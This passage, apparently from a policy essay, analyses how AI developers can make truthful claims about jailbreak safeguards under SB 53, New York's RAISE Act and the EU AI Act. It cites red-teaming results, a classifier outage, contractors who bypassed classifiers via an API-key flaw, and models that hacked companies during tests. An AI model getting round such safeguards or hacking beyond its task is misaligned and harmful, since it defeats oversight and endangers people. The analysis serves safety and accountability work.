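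This rule is well suited to half-truths because it covers "incomplete" answers. Suppose the Commission asks Tarn's maker for all its red-teaming results on biology. The company sends a report of a round in which testers found nothing, but leaves out an earlier round in which they found a universal jailbreak. Everything it sent is accurate, but its answer is incomplete. The company could be fined even if an employee forgot the earlier report, provided the oversight was negligent.

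This rule covers only information given to the Commission, so it doesn't apply to public advertisements, but EU consumer law bans misleading advertising. The AI Act also sets a lower maximum fine, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for misleading national authorities that have asked for information. That rule is more likely to affect businesses that build AI models into regulated products.

### What the Code of Practice requires

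The European Commission needs to know what tests a developer has run before it can ask good questions. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, helps it find out. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

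That chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The code requires these developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SB 53 excludes cyberattacks directed by people, but the code doesn't, so Tarn's developer must assess the risk that the model will write ransomware for a gang.

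Developers that sign this chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it or, in some cases, shortly afterwards. The report must describe the model's safeguards and their limitations, and explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code requires the safeguards to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. A developer that reported only that Tarn "refuses harmful requests" would not have met its commitments.

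The report must also include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If all the samples from a jailbreak test were blunt requests, the AI Office could see that a 99% refusal rate was weak evidence that the safeguards work. The developer must provide any available reports from independent evaluators and update its own report when it has reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. A newly discovered universal jailbreak could require an update.

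The public sees much less than the AI Office. The code requires developers to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them leave out commercially sensitive details. A customer could therefore read a reassuring advertisement while the AI Office has a frank account of the same safeguard's weaknesses.

It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a developer for supplying misleading information if it had not specifically requested the false report. The relevant clause mentions requests for information before it mentions supplying misleading information, so a developer could argue that it covers only replies to requests. The Commission could avoid this dispute by formally requesting the same information. It could also treat a seriously false report as evidence that the developer had failed to assess or reduce its risks, which can lead to the same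 maximum fine.

Developers' duties under this part of the AI Act began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them and impose fines. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fine under these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026. That isn't surprising after four months, because the Commission must hear a company's side before fining it.

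### Whether federal law will override the state laws

Federal law hasn't displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one (preemption), and courts can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

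In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft covers state laws related to AI development. A state could argue that a ban on false statements regulates what companies say rather than how they develop models. That argument would be weaker for the duty to follow a safety framework, so the bill could override the framework duties but leave the ban in place, depending on its final wording.

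The dispute over federal preemption was still going on in late November. Since December 2025, the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws, and it argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

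SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, but it has no similar provision for false statements. Even if Congress overrode the ban on false statements, states could probably still use their general consumer protection laws against false advertising about safeguards.

### "Our classifiers prevent biological misuse"

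Suppose Tarn's maker puts this sentence on its website in December 2026. In the spring, an outside expert took seven hours to find a universal jailbreak that unlocked detailed help with biological weapons. Engineers have blocked it but expect somebody to find another.

California's ban covers the sentence because it describes how the company manages the risk of biological weapons. If "prevent" means that misuse never succeeds, the sentence is false, and the company knows it. The company could argue that people use the word more loosely, as in "locks prevent burglary". But it would struggle to show that such an unqualified statement was reasonable when its own engineers expected another jailbreak. The penalty could reach $1 million. The company would have a better defence if nobody had ever broken the classifiers and the sentence was wrong only because a forgotten setting had switched them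 off for some users, as happened with Anthropic's contractor chats. A court would then ask whether the company should have checked the setting.

In New York, the company faces no penalty under the RAISE Act if it removes the sentence before January 1, 2027. If it leaves the sentence up, the state could argue that the company is still making the claim after the law takes effect. Assuming New York's ban matches California's, the same analysis would then apply as in California, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

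In the EU, the company can't be fined for the website sentence under the rule on misleading the Commission. But if the Commission asks how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks and the company replies with only that sentence, its answer is incomplete because it omits the expert's jailbreak. The company could then be fined up to $360 million.

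## How to state the remaining risk honestly

Tarn's maker could have avoided these penalties by describing what its classifiers had stopped and what had got past them. Anthropic has published two documents that try to do this for its real biological safeguards. In May 2025 it argued that its new safeguards were strong enough. In August 2026 it disclosed that the filters had not been running for about 50,000 people from May 2025 until April 2026.

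### A jailbreak that gave little help

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers models that might significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic assumed such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it aimed to make the jailbreaks that could supply those answers hard to find and quick to fix. It conceded that protection was weaker against plots that need only a little help.

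Anthropic ran a small trial to measure how much a jailbreak helps an amateur. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert had recently developed. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups, while the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search.

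A refusal rate can't show this. The jailbreak got answers out of the model, but they were apparently too poor to be of much use. However, the trial had only eight people in each group. At that size, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed moderate help from the jailbreak. Anthropic called the results preliminary and warned against applying them to all jailbreaks. That was wise, since the best automated jailbreak OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 left the model's hacking ability almost intact.

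Anthropic also published several block rates for the same classifiers. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 test cases that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, and 72.3% and 64.6% on two public tests of biological knowledge. The lower rates are less alarming than they look, because those tests leave out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic did not intend to block everything in them.

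Anthropic did not publish the details of its threat models or its account of how the safeguards work on other companies' platforms. One commentator who compared developers' reports in 2025 thought Anthropic's evidence was decent but did not amount to a full argument that the risk was low. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own safeguards.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 14, 2026, described the 133 million contractor chats. The contractors worked for outside vendors that collect human feedback on Claude's answers. According to The Next Web, most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and many vendors could not have screened out even the least capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

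In a 2025 footnote, Anthropic wrote that it would consider a classifier outage worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected outages to be rare. It also predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". On the vendors' platforms, the classifiers didn't run for eleven months, so nobody needed a jailbreak. This doesn't refute the prediction, which was about publicly known jailbreaks, but the prediction was of little use for those platforms.

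In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one protection. The contractors were exempt in practice, and Anthropic hadn't vetted them.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew this in February, so the rating looks like an honest error. It was also avoidable, because the company had promised in 2025 to keep an inventory of where its models were deployed and whether the safeguards worked there. In August, Anthropic explained that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and changed the rating for that period to low.

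The August account gives the cause, length and scale of the failure, and explains how Anthropic looked for harm. It also admits an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its weakest part is the search for misuse. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither Anthropic's teams nor red-teaming, plus 30 random ones from red-teaming. This review shows how often Claude Sonnet 5 raised a false alarm, but not how many harmful chats it missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged chats would help estimate that number.

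Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason holds only if attackers need sustained help, as Anthropic assumes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one problem, which a single conversation could solve.

Anthropic disclosed a second failure involving its vendors. A few contractors had used a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them roughly two weeks' access to Claude Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning about it. It published both figures, and publishing only the 90 minutes would have been a half-truth.

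ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten controls against model theft, without identifying the six. Even so, the commentator found the incident write-ups more useful than the risk ratings because they were specific enough to be proved wrong. Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic had disclosed failures it could have hidden, but criticised how long they had lasted and how many people they affected.

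Much of the press overlooked the filters. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an unreleased model and the risk of misaligned AI, and The Next Web found that most other coverage also focused on misalignment.

### What a truthful statement needs

A reader needs eight things to judge a claim about safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 report covers all of them to some extent, which is rare, but the public version leaves gaps.

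| What to state | What Anthropic published in 2025 | What readers still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered and not covered | Weapons projects that need weeks of guidance; weaker protection against quicker ones | Which weapons the classifiers target |
| Attackers' skill and budget | Skilled testers took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, to beat an earlier version | How long an amateur would need |
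| Number of attempts | 10,000 automated test cases, based on 25 questions | How many hours experts spent on the final version |
| Known failures | "A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", with fixes available | How many there were |
| Date and version tested | Tests before the May 2025 release; people had attacked older, larger classifiers | How well the smaller ones in the product would resist the same people |
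| Who tested | Staff, bounty hunters and outside partners | Which partners, and what each found |
| What happens after a bypass | Adjustments to the classifiers, often within 1 to 10 days | Whether customers would hear about it |
| What would change the assessment | A list of warning signs, with corrective action within 30 days | How bad each sign would have to get |

The list of harms deserves the most care, because customers tend to assume that a safeguard covers whatever worries them. Anthropic published a diagram of which biology requests Fable 5's classifier blocks and which it allows. A bank worried about fraud could learn from the diagram that the classifier isn't meant to prevent it.

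The number of testers matters as well as the number of attempts. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and noted that the tests with people may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The conclusion may well be right, but readers should know how few people it depends on.

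A company will find it harder to explain away bad news if it has stated in advance what would change its assessment. If a developer writes that it will reconsider its safeguards when experts can break them in under five hours, and an expert then breaks them in three, everybody can see that the developer should reconsider them.

### From jailbreak effort to expected harm

These facts don't by themselves show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, so a critic can see which part to dispute. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long had to write safety cases.

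In 2025, AISI published principles that divide the evaluation of misuse safeguards into five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep checking them after release, and justifies why the evidence and the plan are enough. The order matters because a developer that chooses its standard after seeing the results can always pick one that its safeguards meet.

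Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer follows a similar path, but puts a number on the harm. Once it has estimated how many real attackers would persist for as long as its testers needed, it also estimates how much the model would help them and how much damage they would cause. In simplified form, the extra harm per year is

*N* × *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*

where *N* is the number of people who attempt the crime each year, *s* is the share who get past the safeguards, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are their chances of success with and without the model, and *D* is the average damage.

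Suppose 10,000 amateurs attempt a ransomware attack each year. 1% succeed without Tarn, 5% would succeed with an unguarded Tarn, and each successful attack does $50,000 of damage. An unguarded Tarn would then cause 400 extra successful attacks and $20 million of damage a year. If testers need ten hours to get around the safeguards, and one amateur in ten would keep trying for that long, the safeguards cut this to 40 extra successful attacks and $2 million.

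Tarn's maker could compare that figure with a limit it set beforehand. The developer Clymer and colleagues describe also keeps testing after release, so it can update the estimate and respond before the risk becomes unacceptable.

The least certain number is probably *s*. Developers can time paid testers but can't easily observe how long criminals try before giving up. If three amateurs in ten would spend the ten hours, the extra attacks would triple to 120. The testers may also be less skilled than the best attackers. Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, so an estimate based only on Anthropic's bounty programme would probably have been too optimistic.

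Jailbreaks also spread. If someone publishes one that works for 30 days and 60% of amateurs can use it during that time, the yearly total rises from 40 extra attacks to about 56. The calculation assumes the safeguards are running. If one attacker in twenty found a channel without them, such as the vendors' platforms, the total would be 58, even if the safeguards worked as tested everywhere else.

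For rare catastrophes, the inputs are much more uncertain. In 2025 Anthropic argued that nobody could yet quantify this risk confidently, and it used a qualitative standard instead. In August 2026 it gave ranges for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the chance of a given group attempting to develop one at 1–10%, the chance of success at 1–10%, and the chance that the weapon is then used at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the three gives 0.0005% to 0.2% for each group, a 400-fold range. Mowshowitz thinks the last input is far too low, and a higher figure would raise the result.

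A safety case with such wide ranges can't settle whether the risk is acceptable, but it shows a regulator which numbers to argue about. A developer that publishes the final estimate without its range overclaims, even if every step behind the estimate is sound.

### Rewriting "our model refuses 99.8% of harmful requests"

The 99.8% in the earlier example came from 5,000 blunt requests, of which Tarn answered ten. Suppose its maker also tried public jailbreaks and hired outside experts. It could then replace the slogan with this statement for the public:

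> In October 2026 we sent the Tarn app 5,000 plainly worded harmful requests, and it answered 10. People who disguise their requests succeed far more often. Using jailbreaks already on the internet, our testers got harmful answers in 800 of 2,000 attempts. Tarn did worst on self-harm and fraud, and best on biological weapons. Outside experts also found two ways to get Tarn to answer most hacking requests, one of them in nine hours. We have blocked one and only partly blocked the other. We suspend accounts that misuse Tarn, but usually after they have received some answers. We did not test image abuse or chemical weapons. We will update this page by January 31, or sooner if a serious jailbreak becomes public.

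A regulator needs more detail, and has the staff to use it.

| Item | Statement to the regulator |
|---|---|
| Harms | Tested: biological weapons, hacking, fraud and self-harm. Not tested: chemical weapons, image abuse, and any language except English |
| Attackers | 12 outside experts with $20,000 of model use and no access to classifier scores. No amateurs |
| Attempts | Plain requests: 10 of 5,000 answered (95% interval 0.10% to 0.37%). Public jailbreaks: 5 of 500 succeeded for biology, 215 for hacking, 260 for fraud and 320 for self-harm. Experts: 300 hours each on biology and hacking |
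| Known failures | Two universal jailbreaks for hacking, found after 9 and 31 hours. A reworded version of the second still works on a third of requests. None found for biology |
| Date and version | October 1–28, 2026, Tarn 4.1 app. Business customers can switch off the output classifier, and we have not tested Tarn without it |
| Testers | Two firms that we chose and paid. Both have read this statement and may publish objections |
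| After a bypass | Monitoring caught 70% of the experts' successful sessions, typically after two days. Blocking a reported jailbreak took 4 to 11 days |
| What would change our view | A universal jailbreak for biology, one for hacking in under five hours, or any channel on which classifiers are off by mistake |
| Estimated failures | 600 to 4,200 of every 100,000 harmful requests answered, if 1% to 10% of them contain a jailbreak that works as often as in our tests |

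Both versions still give the old figure, as "10 of 5,000", but follow it immediately with the 800 successful jailbreaks. The public version can omit the interval and the budget because leaving them out doesn't change an ordinary reader's impression, but omitting the 800 would make it a half-truth.

Both versions mostly describe tests with stated dates, but the company would still have to correct the page if a new jailbreak made it misleading. The sentence about the partly blocked jailbreak would protect the company most if somebody used that jailbreak, even though a marketing department would most want to cut it.

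Even this statement could mislead. "Best on biological weapons" is true, but 5 of 500 attempts still succeeded, and at that 1% rate a persistent attacker can get past the safeguard. If the company advertises the biology result, it should also give the 1% rate.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Companies may fear that customers will trust them less after reading a statement like this. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested a similar fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people, including a repeat with a national sample and a field test on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

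People noticed when a figure was given as uncertain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations small. With an effect of that size, a random reader of the plain figure would be more trusting than a random reader of the figure with a warning about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

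This suggests that "800 of 2,000 attempts" may reduce trust in a company less than "no safeguard is perfect", which is vague and gives no number. But the experiments used statistics about the world, and the readers were not deciding whether to buy anything. An admission that a product fails is worse news than a range around an immigration figure. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on claims about AI safeguards, although a developer could do so cheaply by showing different customers different versions of a page.

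The effect of uncertainty on an audience may also depend on its source. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed earlier experiments on science communication and found that error ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive effects, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. A company that reports how often its safeguards fail may therefore lose less trust than one that makes a reassuring claim an outside tester later contradicts.

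### Objections to candour

Detail can help attackers, as developers often argue. A working prompt does, and even the news that hacking safeguards fail in nine hours while biology safeguards hold helps criminals choose a target. But nobody can learn how to carry out an attack from counts, dates and hours. In August Anthropic disclosed that it checked only 0.2% of some of its internal traffic, but withheld the simple ways to switch the monitoring off. It disclosed the filter gap only after closing it. A developer that can't fix a weakness quickly can name the kind of harm and keep the method secret.

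However, the company decides what to redact, and it may hide information that is merely embarrassing. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review part of the August report before publication, and later published the output. The output included the objection that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have published a less detailed account.

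Lawyers worry that opponents will use a company's candour against it in court. The nonprofits suing five AI companies used Anthropic's warning about insurance in this way. Politicians also use companies' disclosures against them. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, Representative Greg Casar and others asked about "potential negligence" in a letter published by Casar's office (2026). A follow-up letter from his office listed questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.

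Candour can also defeat a claim that a company misled investors or customers, and SB 53 excuses a mistaken statement made reasonably and in good faith. Whether candour saves a company money depends largely on how likely concealment is to be discovered. Suppose disclosing a failure would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost sales, while concealing it would cost $100 million if it came out. Concealment is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 10%. Whistleblower protection and inspections raise that chance, which gives companies a reason to be honest that good drafting can't provide.

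A company that wants people to read a caveat can put it in the same sentence as the claim. Participants in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments noticed uncertainty that appeared beside the number, which is evidence against another objection, that readers ignore caveats. Most journalists ignored the filter gap in the fourth section of a 186-page report, but The Next Web put the gap in its headline. Not every customer has to read the long version, as long as somebody does and tells the others.

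The most serious objection is that frank companies lose customers to vague ones. In theory this shouldn't happen, because buyers should assume a silent company has something to hide. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory experiment in which one player could reveal a score to another or withhold it. Players withheld bad scores, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Chatbot customers rarely get such feedback, since most never learn how often a safeguard failed.

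Honest disclosure by one company can't solve this. According to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. That puts Anthropic at the same disadvantage OpenAI had when it published AISI's jailbreaks. Large buyers could help by asking every vendor the same eight questions and treating a blank answer as a bad one. A law requiring all developers to publish the same table would do more, because they could no longer choose to stay silent.

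### Confidential reports and outside checks

Some facts are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish but still important for someone outside the company to know. Aviation has a model for this. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly.

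A similar scheme for AI could have spread news of the filter gap sooner. Anthropic disclosed the gap partly so that other developers would check for the same problem, but it closed the gap in April and published in August. Any competitor with a similar setting may have gone four more months without knowing about the problem. Confidential reports don't help customers directly, though, and companies can use them to avoid telling the public. The regulator should at least be able to publish how many serious failures each company reported.

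Outside reviewers can check whether a company has hidden too much. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed every redacted passage to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic now aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports.

METR also reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). The review didn't cover misuse safeguards. METR had access to five redacted passages and a draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz and The Next Web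 wrote about it.

A reviewer who only reads a report can't find a failure that the company has missed. The February report left out the vendors' platforms, so even a reader who could see every redacted passage would probably not have thought to ask about them. Reviewers also need to test the live system. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

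For classifiers, a simple check would have caught the gap. Every day, the developer or an inspector could send a harmless test message, which the classifiers are set to block, through every channel people use to reach the model. If the model answers, the classifiers are off on that channel. This works even when the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logs, but only if somebody has a complete list of the channels.
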